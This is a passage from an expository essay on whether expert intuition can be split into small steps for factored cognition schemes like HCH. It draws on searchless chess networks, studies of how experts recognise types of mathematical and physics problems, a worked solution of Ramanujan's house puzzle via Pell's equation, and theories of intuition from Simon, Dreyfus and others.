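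In blitz games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299. The researchers used this lower figure to set the scale for their own tournament between chess programs, so the network is also rated 2299 there.

Elo ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, so a gap of almost 600 points need not be a contradiction. If everyone in a pool gained 300 points, the predicted results of games within it would stay the same. Most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so few games could keep the two scales aligned.

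The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. In training, every position with a forced checkmate counted as a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate was three moves away or five. The network keeps no record of its earlier moves, so it could drift from one winning plan to another without completing either. People tend to resign in such positions, whereas programs play on and may escape with a draw. A chess master who reviewed the games also noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may exploit more reliably than people do. Ruoss and colleagues offered these as possible explanations but did not measure how much each contributes.

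They also made a small exception to the rule against search. When the network gave all its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, they had Stockfish confirm this and choose among the five. This could only help once the game was almost won, but it means 2895 is not quite a score for recognition alone.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call such networks master-strength. They point out that online ratings run well above in-person ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. The choice of blitz matters because it also deprives the human opponents of most of their time to search. The result is still strong evidence for the first half of the recognition argument's first premise. A system that never explicitly looks beyond its own next move can beat very good players, at least when they have to play fast.

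The strongest networks of this kind come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela normally combines search with a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates who is winning. Miłosz and colleagues tested its BT4 network using the policy alone, so it chose each move in a single pass. It solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles but only 77% of positions that required a forced checkmate in four moves. If a solution counts only when all four of the attacker's moves are correct, 77% corresponds to about 94% accuracy on each move, so even rare errors add up over four moves.

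Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by having it play against itself without search. Their best method raised the two scores to 94.9% and 81%, with little or no change in playing strength. Another version, trained only on puzzles, gained the most in tactics but lost about 260 Elo points in games. Puzzle scores are therefore an unreliable guide to how well a network plays overall.

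### What happens in a single pass

One of these networks turns a position into a move in a single pass, which looks like an extreme case of recognition. The pass runs through layers, however, each working on the results of the one before, and researchers have begun to examine what these layers do.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke BT4's computation down into many separate features, most of them inactive in any given position. They looked at which squares activated a feature, then removed its contribution to see how later features and the final choice of move changed. One feature in the first layer is active on squares that hold an opposing knight. One in layer 13 tends to mark squares where the player's own queen or rook could give checkmate, and one in layer 14 almost always marks the destination square of the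 network's preferred move. In general, information about individual pieces becomes information about a particular move as it passes through the network, although a feature in the second layer already responds to some threats of checkmate.

Some of this computation may amount to looking ahead. Miłosz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues, which found evidence that a Leela network, while choosing a move, represents the best moves later in the line. This doesn't mean the network works like a chess engine, which explicitly tries out moves and compares the results. Lin and colleagues found that BT4 processes rival moves largely in parallel, through separate sets of features. Still, if the network's choice of a first move depends on a later one, then part of what looks like recognition is a form of look-ahead.

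A network can also find the right move and fail to play it. Miłosz and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sandmann and colleagues tested a smaller Leela network on puzzles with only one winning move. The middle layers had often found this move, but the last layer replaced it with a safer-looking one. When the researchers counteracted this preference for safety, the network played the winning move in most of these cases.

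Similarly, in 71% of the puzzles that BT4 failed, the correct move was its second choice. In one position that Lin and colleagues analysed, White has mate in one by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29%, but it gave 36% to a pawn capture that only puts the king in check. It had detected that a bishop supported the queen's attack, but it seems to have given too much weight to defensive considerations around one of its own pawns. A beginner who checked each legal move for checkmate would have found the win.

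These findings bear on the first premise's contrast between recognition and reasoning. Ramanujan reported no intermediate steps, and a chess master may see a good move in a second or two, but this doesn't show that either reached the answer in one step. The networks also produce a move in one go, yet they compute it through a sequence of steps in which later ones build on earlier ones and can even undo them. If human recognition is similar, it differs from explicit reasoning in that its steps are hidden from the person who takes them. Someone might still be able to identify some of these steps and carry them out separately, although Lin and colleagues needed a large technical effort to trace even a few in a network whose every number they could read.

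Ruoss and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the sequence matters. They trained small networks of equal size but with different numbers of layers. The two-layer network solved 55% of the puzzles and the four-layer network 41%, while those with eight or more layers solved about 80%. More layers did not always help, as the drop at four layers shows, and going from 16 to 32 brought no further gain. But the large improvement at eight layers is what one would expect if good play requires several steps in a row.

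### What search still adds

A network has the same number of layers for every position, so it can't spend longer on a difficult one. Search removes this limit. AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. The program uses the policy to choose which moves to try and the value to estimate how good the resulting positions are, then uses these estimates to decide where to look next. Ruoss and colleagues tested both programs with and without search, and compared them with their own network and Stockfish.

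| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | Predicted value of each move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero | Policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value after each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela (T82 network) | Policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela (T82 network) | Value after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
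| Leela (T82 network) | Search with 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive as input, so the fairest comparisons are within AlphaZero and within Leela. Leela gained 126 Elo points by evaluating the position after each legal move instead of relying on its policy, and another 440 from a full search. A 440-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 93% under the usual Elo formula. Search also reduced Leela's failures on puzzles from 4.1% to 0.4%. Ruoss and colleagues' network remained more than 400 points behind the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

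Recognition alone can therefore produce very strong chess, but not the best chess. The other half of the first premise is that explicit reasoning can't match recognition with a tolerable amount of work. In chess, it can if the amount of work doesn't matter. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, used evaluation rules that its developers had largely written by hand and examined on the order of 100 million positions per second.

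People could not make up for a lack of patterns in this way. Gobet suggests that a person can process perhaps eight positions per minute. If all 1,010,101 workers in Ought's tree spent their full 15 minutes doing only this, they would examine about 120 million positions. That is more than a century of human work, and it roughly equals one second of Deep Blue's search, while a computer in a tournament game has minutes for each move. In chess, then, the premise holds by a wide margin for human workers without a pattern library, but for machines it depends on how much computation each step takes.

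Search takes far less computation when each step can draw on learned patterns. Leela gained its 440 points from only 400 simulations, because its network directed the search towards promising moves and judged the resulting positions well. The simulations also divide the work into small pieces. Each time the program calls the network, it supplies a single position and gets back move probabilities and an estimate of who is winning. The network doesn't need the rest of the search tree, but it applies everything it has learned about chess to that position.

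## How mathematicians recognise types of problem

Mathematics has no rating system like that of chess, and no equivalent of a chess position that people can be asked to rebuild from memory. Psychologists have therefore mostly studied whether people can tell what type a problem is, how soon they can tell, and which features they use. Many explain the results with problem schemas. A problem schema is stored knowledge that links a description of a class of problems to a method for solving them, much as a chess player's chunk may bring a move to mind.

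### Recognising algebra problems from their first words

One familiar type in school algebra involves boats on rivers. Suppose a steamer travels downstream for 10 hours, turns round, travels upstream for 10 hours, and ends up 40 miles from its dock. How fast is the current? The problem can be solved without knowing the boat's own speed, though it may not look that way. The current adds to that speed on the way down and subtracts from it on the way back, so the two distances differ by 20 hours' worth of current. That difference is 40 miles, so the current flows at 2 miles per hour. Someone with a schema for these problems knows from the start that subtracting one distance from the other will get rid of the unknown speed.

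Hinsley, Hayes and Simon (1977) slowly read algebra problems aloud to people who were used to solving them. More than half had settled on a problem type after hearing less than a fifth of the text. After the words "a river steamer", one listener predicted that the question would compare the times upstream and downstream.

However, Blessing (1992) points out in *How Content Affects the Categorization and Problem Solving of Algebra Word Problems* that every problem in this test had the cover story typical of its type. A listener who hears about a steamer and expects a river problem may simply know that textbooks use steamers in river problems.

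In *Problem Content Affects the Categorization and Solutions of Problems*, Blessing and Ross (1994) wrote three versions of each problem, with the same solution but different stories. One story was usual for that type of problem, one was neutral, and one suggested a different type, such as a problem about speed and distance that sounded like one about interest. Twelve graduates of a specialist mathematics and science school read the problems one phrase at a time. After each phrase, they said what type of problem they thought it was and what they expected to come next. Another 24 graduates had three minutes to solve each problem.

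| | Typical story | Neutral story | Misleading story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text read before recognising the type | 29% | 55% | 79% |
| Problems categorised correctly by the end | 48 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| Average score for the solution | 73% | 77% | 64% |
| Average minutes before writing the final equation | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.63 |

Much of the early recognition was therefore an educated guess based on the story. This was useful when the story was typical, but when it was misleading, people chose the wrong type, or none, about a quarter of the time, even after reading the whole problem. People recognised problems with neutral stories later than those with typical ones, but didn't solve them measurably worse. But when Blessing and Ross added irrelevant details to the problems, another 16 graduates scored 66% with typical stories and 58% with neutral ones. Knowing the type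 early seems to help people decide what to ignore.

### Sorting problems by surface or by principle

An expert who relied only on a problem's story would often go wrong, so researchers have looked for signs that experts recognise something deeper. The best-known study is about physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them.

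The undergraduates and the PhD students both sorted the problems into between eight and nine piles on average, but they used different criteria. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating disks, and seven put together two about blocks on a slope. Six of the PhD students paired two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved with the conservation of energy. Six also paired two that called for Newton's second law.

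The PhD students took about 45 seconds per problem on the first sort, compared with 30 for the undergraduates. Larkin, McDermott and colleagues wrote in *Science* that patterns guide an expert to the relevant knowledge in a fraction of a second. The PhD students' longer times are compatible with this, because an expert could think of a principle that quickly and still take much longer to confirm it.

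Chi and colleagues saw something like this when they asked two physicists to think aloud. One of them read that a block "is dropped from a height" and immediately suspected the problem was about conservation of energy. She read on to check that the situation had a definite beginning and end, and that no energy would be lost to friction. On average, she named her first candidate principle after reading about 20% of a problem.

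A novice read all of the same problem, which asked how far the falling block would compress a spring. He recalled a formula for gravity and one for springs, and set the two forces equal. That gives the point where the block could rest on the spring, not the greatest compression.

The experts seem to have relied on words that the novices also noticed. In a separate test, eight graduate students and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. The graduate students circled fewer words, and the novices had circled almost all of those too. The experts also used features that the text did not mention, such as "a before and after situation", which they had to infer from the words. Chi and colleagues call these second-order features.

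Novices may therefore fail because they do not know the types. *Choosing the right solution approach* (Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler, 2011) suggests that they may instead know the types but describe the problem to themselves in too little detail to see which one it fits.

The study's main finding has not held up as well as its fame suggests. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to replicate the sorting result often fail, because the difference between experts and novices depends heavily on which problems are chosen. In *Empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, they add that simple statistics usually show no significant difference between the groups. The study's follow-up tasks that produced most of the detail about reasoning had only one to four participants each.

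Mason and Singh reused some of the original problems in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* and also got results that contrast with those from 1981. Their related article, *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, describes a much larger sample of three classes with over 100 students each.

Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mainly on principles when judging whether two problems had similar solutions, but that superficial similarity clearly made their judgements worse. It seems safe to conclude that experts can recognise a problem by its principle, but less safe to conclude that novices can't, or that sorting cards is a good way to tell the two groups apart.

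Even a reliable difference between experts and novices might reflect talent rather than training, since people who notice structure easily may be more likely to do a PhD. In 1982, Schoenfeld and Herrmann avoided this difficulty by testing the same students before and after an intensive month-long course in mathematical problem solving. They asked the students to sort mathematical problems by similarity and compared their groupings with those of mathematics professors. Before the course, the students sorted mostly by the words and objects in the problems. Afterwards, they sorted more like the professors, by the principles or methods needed to solve them.

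This fits an earlier study by Edward Silver, described in *Selecting analogous problems*, in which good problem solvers sorted word problems by their mathematical structure and poor ones were more influenced by the story. Students can therefore begin, within a month, to learn at least part of what experts recognise. That is far less time than the long experience in the recognition argument's fourth premise, but these students were learning to group ready-made problems, not to do research.

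### Geometry proofs with most of the steps missing

Sorting tasks show that people recognise a type, but not how this helps them find a solution. Koedinger and Anderson (1989), in *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving*, studied this by asking five skilled solvers to think aloud while planning proofs. Two were mathematics graduate students, two were psychologists with long experience of geometry, and one taught geometry at a high school. Four solved the same problem and the fifth solved eight, giving 12 recordings.

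In one problem, D is a point on side AC of triangle ABC. The line BD meets AC at a right angle and cuts the angle at B in half. The task is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. A full proof takes seven steps. It shows that the angles at D are equal, that the angles at B are equal and that the two smaller triangles share the side BD. The triangles are therefore congruent (the same shape and size), so AD equals DC.

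One solver had a plan within 13 seconds. He noted that the angles on both sides of D were right angles, read that BD bisected the angle at B, and said he was done. He had made only two inferences and hadn't yet looked at what he was supposed to prove. Once he knew the triangles were congruent, he could prove any equality between their matching parts.

Koedinger and Anderson explain this with diagram configurations, common geometric figures that experts store together with facts about them. One configuration consists of two triangles that share a side. The solver knows that if the triangles are congruent, five equalities hold, two between sides and three between angles. The solver also knows six pairs of these equalities, any one of which is enough to prove the rest. If the problem supplies one of these pairs, the solver gets the other three equalities at once.

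The researchers built this idea into a computer model called DC. The model first looks for known configurations in the diagram and connects each with its facts. It then marks the facts that the problem supplies, and finally looks for a chain of configurations that leads to the goal. They think the first stage contributes most to solving the problem, because it usually leaves so few possibilities that the search is easy. *Abstract planning and perceptual chunks*, the longer 1990 article on the model, suggests that the same stored configurations could help explain why experts remember the state of a problem better, which would connect geometry with the recall experiments in chess.

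Koedinger and Anderson also argue that experts don't acquire these configurations just by merging proof steps they have often taken in sequence, because the steps they skip match the parts of the diagram too closely. If this is right, the library contains more than shortened versions of the written rules. However, the evidence comes from only five people, and from a subject in which a drawing helps a lot in finding the answer.

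In each case, the solvers could fill in the missing steps afterwards. Koedinger and Anderson describe what remains after planning as a series of trivial subproblems, each one to three steps long. Subworkers in a tree like HCH could easily handle these, but someone first has to recognise the configurations that break the proof into such small pieces.

### How mathematicians begin

There is much less evidence about research mathematicians. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, describes how mathematicians and students began three problems that a high school student could in principle solve. He doesn't report how many people took part or how often they succeeded, so his account is closer to a teacher's observation than to an experiment.

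One problem was to prove, for any four numbers a, b, c and d between 0 and 1, that

$$(1-a)(1-b)(1-c)(1-d) > 1-a-b-c-d.$$

Most students multiplied out the left side and got lost among the terms. Nearly all the mathematicians began with two of the numbers. With two numbers, the left side is 1 − a − b + ab, which is larger than 1 − a − b because ab is positive. They then multiplied by (1 − c) to get the result for three numbers, and by (1 − d) to get it for four.

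Another problem asked for the sum

$$\frac{1}{2!}+\frac{2}{3!}+\cdots+\frac{n}{(n+1)!},$$

where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. Most students tried to put everything over a common denominator. A typical mathematician remarked that it looked messy and worked out a few cases. The first three sums are 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24, which suggests that the answer is always 1 − 1/(n+1)!.

The last problem was to prove that if $2^n-1$ is prime, then n is also prime. Mathematicians saw almost automatically that they should assume the opposite and derive a contradiction. If n were a product rs of two smaller numbers, $2^n-1$ would be divisible by $2^r-1$ and so could not be prime. Many students said they had no idea where to begin.

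Here the mathematicians recognised a promising way to start, not a complete solution. After seeing the solutions, many of the students acknowledged that they had met similar ones before. They knew the methods but had not thought of them while working on the problems.

### Ramanujan's street

Ramanujan's puzzle about the houses is a useful test case because we can write out the whole solution and see where recognition comes in. Let the house be number x on a street of n houses. The whole numbers from 1 to m add up to m(m+1)/2, so the numbers to the left of the house add up to x(x−1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n+1)/2 − x(x+1)/2. The puzzle requires these totals to be equal, which simplifies to

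$$x^2=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 8 and adding 1 gives $8x^2+1=4n^2+4n+1$, and the right side is the square of 2n+1. If we write a for 2n+1 and b for 2x, the condition becomes

$$a^2-2b^2=1.$$

This is an example of Pell's equation, in which one looks for whole numbers a and b with $a^2-Db^2=1$ for some fixed D. Dividing by $b^2$ shows that $(a/b)^2$ is only slightly more than 2, so a/b must be a fraction very close to the square root of 2. Such fractions come from the continued fraction

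$$\sqrt{2}=1+\cfrac{1}{2+\cfrac{1}{2+\cfrac{1}{2+\cdots}}}$$

Cutting it off at successive points produces a series of fractions called convergents: 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Each fraction p/q leads to the next one, (p+2q)/(p+q). We also have

$$(p+2q)^2-2(p+q)^2=-(p^2-2q^2),$$

so the value of $p^2-2q^2$ alternates between −1 and 1. Every second convergent, starting with 3/2, therefore solves the equation.

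| Convergent a/b | Houses on the street, n = (a−1)/2 | Number of the house, x = b/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3363/2378 | 1681 | 1189 |

By a standard theorem, every positive whole-number solution appears among the convergents. Since the street has between 50 and 500 houses, the answer must be house 204 on a street of 288. The house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706.

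Anyone who remembers school algebra can check each of these steps, but it is hard to see beforehand why one would multiply by 8 and introduce a and b. Someone who suspects Pell's equation has a reason to do so, because these changes put the puzzle into the standard form.

The suspicion could have come from a rough look at the condition $x^2=n(n+1)/2$. On a long street, n(n+1) is almost the square of n, so the condition nearly requires one square to be twice another. A forum commenter replying to Alex Zhu's post about HCH and Ramanujan used this reasoning to argue that an experienced mathematician could recognise the type of puzzle within a minute. The commenter added that getting from Pell's equation to continued fractions would take 0.2 seconds, because the association is so well known.

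These times are guesses, but the derivation makes them plausible. Ramanujan had also worked a great deal on continued fractions. His remark that he knew the form of the answer as soon as he heard the question would then accurately describe recognising a slightly disguised problem of a familiar type, much as the physicist recognised an energy problem from a falling block.

The puzzle can be solved without this recognition. A street of 50 to 500 houses allows only 451 values of n, so 451 workers could each check whether n(n+1)/2 is a square for one value. They would find that the street has 288 houses, but not the rule for longer streets.

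It takes less work to start with small cases, as Schoenfeld's mathematicians did with the sum. Checking streets of up to 49 houses gives the lengths 1, 8 and 49. Someone might notice that 49 is six times 8, minus 1, plus 2. Applying the same rule to 8 and 49 gives 288, and applying it again gives 1681. The workers would still have to spot the pattern and prove it, but they could do this without having heard of Pell's equation. Ramanujan's answer was faster and explained more, but the puzzle is a poor example of a problem that short-lived workers could not solve.

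### Known types and new connections

The disagreement about Ramanujan goes beyond one puzzle. Zhu wrote that Ramanujan reasoned in a way that was new to the mathematicians around him and that no one had shared since. The commenter replied that Ramanujan probably didn't think very differently from other brilliant mathematicians, and that a system able to imitate modern Fields medalists should be able to imitate him too.

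The reply relies partly on the mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved each of the 3,542 theorems in the notebooks that Ramanujan filled before he went to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step and that nothing simply "came to" him. His view is valuable because he knows the results unusually well, but it is partly an inference, since the notebooks give little or no proof of most results.

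Berndt's best example of recall that looked like discovery is a remark Ramanujan made in hospital. The mathematician G. H. Hardy, who was visiting him, said that the number of his cab, 1729, seemed dull. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). According to Berndt, Ramanujan had recorded this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge, so he was recalling a discovery he had made years earlier.

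The same caution applies to the street puzzle. Joseph-Louis Lagrange had proved in the eighteenth century that continued fractions solve Pell's equation, so Ramanujan did not have to discover the connection, but someone originally did. The studies of algebra, physics and geometry reveal little about how people make such discoveries. To score the answers, the researchers needed problems whose types or proofs they already knew, so they could only measure how well people recognised what others had already found.

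In 1981, Alan Schoenfeld recorded experts and novices working on mathematical problems unusual enough that even the experts had to search for a solution. About once a minute, the experts remarked on how the work was going, whether an approach was likely to succeed, or how hard the next part would be. The novices tended to choose one approach with little thought about whether it would work and stick to it for ten or twenty minutes.

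One possible explanation is that the experts were still recognising familiar patterns, such as a line of work that resembled earlier failures or a subproblem of a kind they knew. These patterns would then guide the search for a new result, as the networks guide search in chess programs. Even the street puzzle draws on facts about sums of consecutive numbers, squares, Pell's equation and continued fractions, all of which a solver may know without ever having put them together. If Berndt is right, Ramanujan's new theorems also came from long chains of such steps, most of which he never wrote down.

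## What it could mean to say that intuition cannot be divided

Ramanujan reported no steps between hearing the street puzzle and knowing the form of its answer, and Shah concluded that this kind of thinking would be hard to divide. Shah was inferring what a team could divide from what an expert can report. Whether that inference is valid depends on what intuition is, which psychologists and philosophers were debating long before anyone proposed HCH.

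### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon gave the best-known definition of intuition, that it is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, he imagines an expert cook who says she has no systematic rules for how long to leave a dish in the oven and just uses her intuition. Simon thinks people use this word when an expert answers quickly but can't describe in detail what produced the answer. He argues that a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that this information contains the answer.

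He compares this to recognising a friend. We know at once who it is without knowing which features we relied on, and we couldn't describe those features well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out.

Simon models an expert's memory as a large set of productions, which are if-then rules like those he and Chase proposed for chess. He compares it to an indexed encyclopedia. When a doctor notices certain symptoms, one production may bring a diagnosis to mind, and the diagnosis may then trigger another that brings up a treatment. A production's condition can also match something the expert only imagines, so Simon sees no conflict between intuition and deliberate analysis.

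### Experts who follow no rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of early AI research, developed a rival account with his brother Stuart. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, they describe five stages of learning a skill. A novice chess player learns a value for each piece and a rule for when to exchange pieces. An advanced beginner learns from examples to notice features that have no precise definition, such as a weakened king's side. A competent player chooses a plan so that fewer things need attention. A proficient player sees what to aim for but still has to work out how to achieve it, while an expert also sees the right move.

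On this account, experience teaches experts to divide situations that once looked alike into finer and finer classes, each with its own response, which is more than practising the beginner's rules until they run unconsciously. The expert "is simply not following any rules!" Experts who are asked for their rules can only recall the ones they learned in school and no longer use. Dreyfus and Dreyfus think this is why programs built from experts' stated rules performed worse than the experts. They allow that experts with enough time reflect on their intuitions, for instance by trying to see the situation differently.

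*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) makes the stronger claim that experience changes an expert's brain in ways that no one can describe at a higher level than the neurons. It rejects the idea that experts store tens of thousands of separate cases and look up the most similar ones. Such a theory would have to explain what makes two cases similar, and what happens when similar cases call for different responses.

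Herbert Simon and Hubert Dreyfus disagreed bitterly about AI but agreed on much about intuition. Gobet and Chassy point out in *Expertise and Intuition* that both thought it is fast and fluent, depends on perception, and takes long practice. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also cite the estimate that a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position, a figure of the same order of magnitude as Simon's. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether recognition has parts. Simon's expert matches particular cues, whereas the Dreyfuses' expert responds to the position as "an unanalyzable whole".

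Dreyfus and Dreyfus cite an informal experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international master, as evidence that experts can do without analysis. Kaplan had to add up numbers he heard at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds per move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Gobet and Chassy object that the account leaves out details needed to judge the result, such as how the opponent reacted to the unusual conditions. In larger, controlled experiments by Robbins and colleagues, players chose substantially worse moves in tactical positions when a second task occupied their attention.

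Hubert Dreyfus argued that chess programs based on search and rules of thumb could not reach expert level, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. But in 1992 he and his brother saw no obvious theoretical reason why neural networks could not succeed at chess, and networks that play without search have since done so. These networks also give a reason to doubt the brothers' stronger claim. Lin and colleagues found features in one of them that track recognisable things, such as the squares where a queen or rook could give checkmate. Human brains may be different, but knowledge learned from a huge number of examples is evidently not always impossible to describe.

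### Seeing the whole board through small patterns

Gobet and Chassy use template theory to explain how a chess player can come to see a position as a whole without taking it in all at once. In their computer model, CHREST, a simulated eye sees at most 25 of the 64 squares at a time. The program looks for familiar chunks among the pieces there, and the largest chunk found so far helps determine where it looks next. Its short-term memory holds only three chunks, but one of them can be a template, which the program fills in with pieces from later glances. Gobet and Chassy conclude that some aspects of intuition can be holistic even though "the mechanisms that lead to them are local".

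Dreyfus and Dreyfus had objected that Simon didn't explain how players settle on one move when several chunks suggest different ones. CHUMP, a related program that also chooses moves, lets the chunks vote, taking into account how often each move accompanied each pattern in the master games it learned from. It did better in positions that required general judgement, which is often considered typical of intuition, than in tactical ones. But its overall level of play was low, so it shows that local patterns can produce a choice of move, but not that they can match a master's choice.

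One test position gives some evidence that human masters also build their view of the board from parts. Black was threatening checkmate with a queen some distance from White's king. None of the chunks that CHREST recognised in five seconds contained both pieces. Only one of four human masters who looked at the same position noticed the threat. This would be expected if masters recognise local patterns, though four players are very few.

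### When an intuition deserves trust

An expert can recognise something quickly and still be wrong. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they accept Simon's definition and argue that intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had enough practice, with rapid and unequivocal feedback, to learn them.

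Feeling confident in an intuition does not make it correct. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half the students at top American universities say the ball costs 10 cents, the first answer that comes to mind, but it costs 5 cents.

Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, and a player often discovers a tactical mistake on the opponent's next move. Mathematics is also regular, in the sense that a theorem that follows from the axioms today will still follow tomorrow. But patterns in small cases can mislead. The formula $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but equals 41 × 41 when n is 40.

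Feedback is less dependable in mathematical research. A student can check an exercise within minutes, whereas a researcher may wait decades to learn whether a conjecture is true. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that lists mathematicians among the professionals with genuine expertise, but they warn that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Mathematicians probably have better intuitions about the next step in a proof, which they can soon test, than about famous open problems.

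D'Alessandro and Stevens define mature intuition in mathematics as a capacity for "fast, fluent, reliable and insightful inference". The recognition argument depends on intuition being reliable, because a tree of workers loses nothing by failing to reproduce an expert's bad hunches.

### What awareness cannot split

In *Intuition*, Rafael Harth proposes that people use the word "intuition" for results they can't explain afterwards. He supports this with three examples: catching a ball, working out 8 × 5, and immediately feeling that a mathematical conjecture is true. In each case, the brain reaches a result without conscious reasoning, but people would normally speak of intuition only for the conjecture. Harth argues that this is because catching a ball doesn't seem to need explaining, and anyone can justify 40 by adding up five eights.

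Suppose the person then finds a short proof of the conjecture. When asked why it is true, the person will now give the proof instead of appealing to intuition. But the proof doesn't change how they first arrived at the belief, so Harth rejects the idea that intuition is a separate mode of thinking.

The essay calls the hidden operations in a person's cognitive library "primitives". People differ in which ones they have. A computer scientist may know that $2^{10}$ is 1024, while someone else has to start at 2 and double it nine times. To double 512 at the end, that person might add 500 and 500, then 12 and 12, and then combine the results, taking a dozen steps to reach an answer the computer scientist reaches in one.

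Harth says that primitives are indivisible only "from the perspective of awareness". The essay then presents our inability to decompose them as a problem for factored cognition. A computer scientist can't hand half of this act of recall to a colleague, but a team doesn't need to divide that act if it can reach 1024 another way, such as by doubling. Whether the alternative is practical depends on how much work it takes. Nine doublings take little work, but replacing everything that a grandmaster recognises might take a lot.

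Factored cognition also doesn't require every mental operation to be divisible. Each worker in HCH has to combine the answers to their subquestions, and Harth notes that this happens entirely inside the worker's head. Indivisible operations are an obstacle only when a problem requires ones that the workers lack and can't easily replace. Harth doubts that a tree of workers could create many new operations.

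### Four claims about division

When people say that intuition cannot be divided, they may mean any of the following:

- The expert cannot report the steps.
- No one can match the situation piece by piece, because recognition needs all of it at once. This is the recognition argument's second premise.
- No one can pass on the pattern library in words that a worker without it could use. This is the third premise.
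- Separate learners cannot build the library between them, because each learner needs long experience of their own. This is close to the fourth premise.

The inability to report steps often makes the argument's premises seem plausible, although it is not itself a premise. Harth's three examples and a master's judgement of a chess position can show whether it supports those premises.

| | Can the expert report the steps? | Can workers handle the pieces separately? | Can words pass on the knowledge? | Can separate learners build it up? |
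|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball | Usually not | Yes | The rule, but perhaps not the skill | The rule, but perhaps not the skill |
| 8 × 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judging a chess position | Only in part | In part | In part | Yes, for a network |
| Feeling that a conjecture is true | No | Unknown | The proof, but perhaps not the feeling | Unknown |

In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) asked 18 people who considered themselves good at ball games to imagine a ball thrown towards them from 20 metres away and explain how they would know whether to move. Some credited experience. Others said they would judge by the highest point of the ball's flight, which doesn't work. Only one mentioned the changing angle of his gaze, and his theory of how to use it was wrong.

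According to Reed and colleagues, catchers run at a speed that keeps this angle rising at a slower and slower rate. If the angle starts to fall, the ball will land in front of them, and if it rises faster and faster, the ball will go over their head. The rule takes a sentence or two to state, even though the people who follow it don't know it. One worker could measure the angle, a second could compare successive measurements, and a third could tell the catcher which way to run, though they would have to work much faster than anyone in Ought's tree.

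The rule also didn't have to come from any one catcher's experience. It goes back to a 1968 mathematical analysis of the ball's flight, which later researchers tested against people's movements. A person who has read the rule may still drop the ball, since catching also requires tracking the ball and running at the right speed. The example shows that people can state and divide the knowledge behind a skill, but not that reading about it can replace practice.

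Most people recall the answer to 8 × 5 immediately and can't say how they retrieved it. Yet two workers could each calculate 4 × 5, and a third could add the results. The answer also fits in one short sentence, and ten children could each learn one row of the multiplication table, so that together they knew all of it. This example shows that being unable to report the steps doesn't imply any of the other three claims.

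A defender of the recognition argument could reply that multiplication is too easy an example, and that the argument is about much larger libraries of patterns. That is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The obstacle is then the size of the library or the way its patterns fit together, and we cannot infer either from the expert's inability to report the steps.

A chess master who glances at a position and says that White is better can usually name a plan or a type of position, but seldom mentions the small clusters of pieces. CHREST and CHUMP suggest that at least some of this recognition works cluster by cluster. People can also write down part of the knowledge, as Deep Blue's developers did in its evaluation rules. But nobody has a precise definition of a weakened king's side, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus think learners need examples to recognise one.

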